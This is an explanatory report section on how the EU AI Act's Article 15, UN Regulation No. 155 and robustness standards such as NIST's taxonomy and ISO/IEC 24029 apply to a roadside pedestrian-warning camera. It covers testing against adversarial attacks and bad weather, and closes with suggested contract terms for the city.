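Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components used to manage road traffic, so the article would probably cover the roadside camera if the junction were in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) clarified that a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera that warns drivers about pedestrians fits that description, but one that only counts cars for planning probably doesn't.

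The 2026 regulation also postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I. Systems already in use by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and drones, because the Act leaves their detailed requirements to separate vehicle and aviation laws.

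The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, which could matter for a camera that adapts to its own predictions. Paragraph 5 covers attacks and names adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article gives no numbers for any of these requirements.

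Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that paragraph 4 covers unintentional causes, such as distribution shift, and paragraph 5 covers deliberate ones. This division makes it easy to test the two separately. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists robustness tests and cybersecurity tests as separate items, so a supplier could complete both without testing an attack on the camera in fog.

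Still, the law arguably requires more. Paragraph 1 also requires cybersecurity to be consistent throughout the lifecycle, and a roadside camera's lifecycle includes bad weather. A supplier who has tested attacks only on clear images has little evidence of that consistency. However, Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define "consistent". They suggest that low variance over time could count, but a camera that is equally easy to fool every day would also have low variance.

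They also read Article 15 as requiring an assessment of each component, followed by an overall assessment that combines the results. For the junction, the supplier should also attack the complete system, because separate tests of the model, tracker and network could miss failures that arise only when they work together.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission asked for them by April 2025, and the 2026 regulation gives their late preparation as one reason for the postponement. Under that regulation, a high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This could further separate the assessment of attacks from that of shift.

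### Vehicle rules and technical standards

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets cybersecurity rules for approving vehicles. It covers cars that receive the roadside camera's warnings, but not the camera itself. Manufacturers must assess the risks, including those from external systems, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval. Approval authorities also test a sample of the security measures. After vehicles go on sale, manufacturers must monitor them continually for attacks and report at least once a year.

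The regulation's list of threats includes forged messages and manipulated sensor data. To counter forged messages, the vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives, which wouldn't stop a compromised camera with a valid identity. For manipulated sensors, the regulation gives the example of a magnet near a gearbox sensor, and the listed remedy is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. A poster can fool a car's camera without anyone accessing the car. Manufacturers must find another remedy if the listed one isn't sufficient, so the regulation could still cover posters, but it doesn't require a test with them.

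It also sets no minimum robustness score and doesn't require manufacturers to test attacks and bad weather together. But national approval authorities must tell one another what minimum performance levels they use, so they could introduce a threshold in practice.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks meant to give future standards and guides a common language. It can help the city describe its threat model precisely, but it isn't a test and has no pass mark.

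ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, is closer to a testing guide. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which prove properties of a network. Both leave the required level of robustness to the user, and neither requires a combined test of attack and shift.

The city can fill this gap in its contract with the supplier. The contract could list the combinations of conditions and attacks to test, set a maximum rate of missed pedestrians for each, and require the supplier to run the tests on the device that will go into the cabinet. It should also state how much computing time and knowledge of the system the attacker is assumed to have, because a supplier could otherwise pass by using a weak attack.
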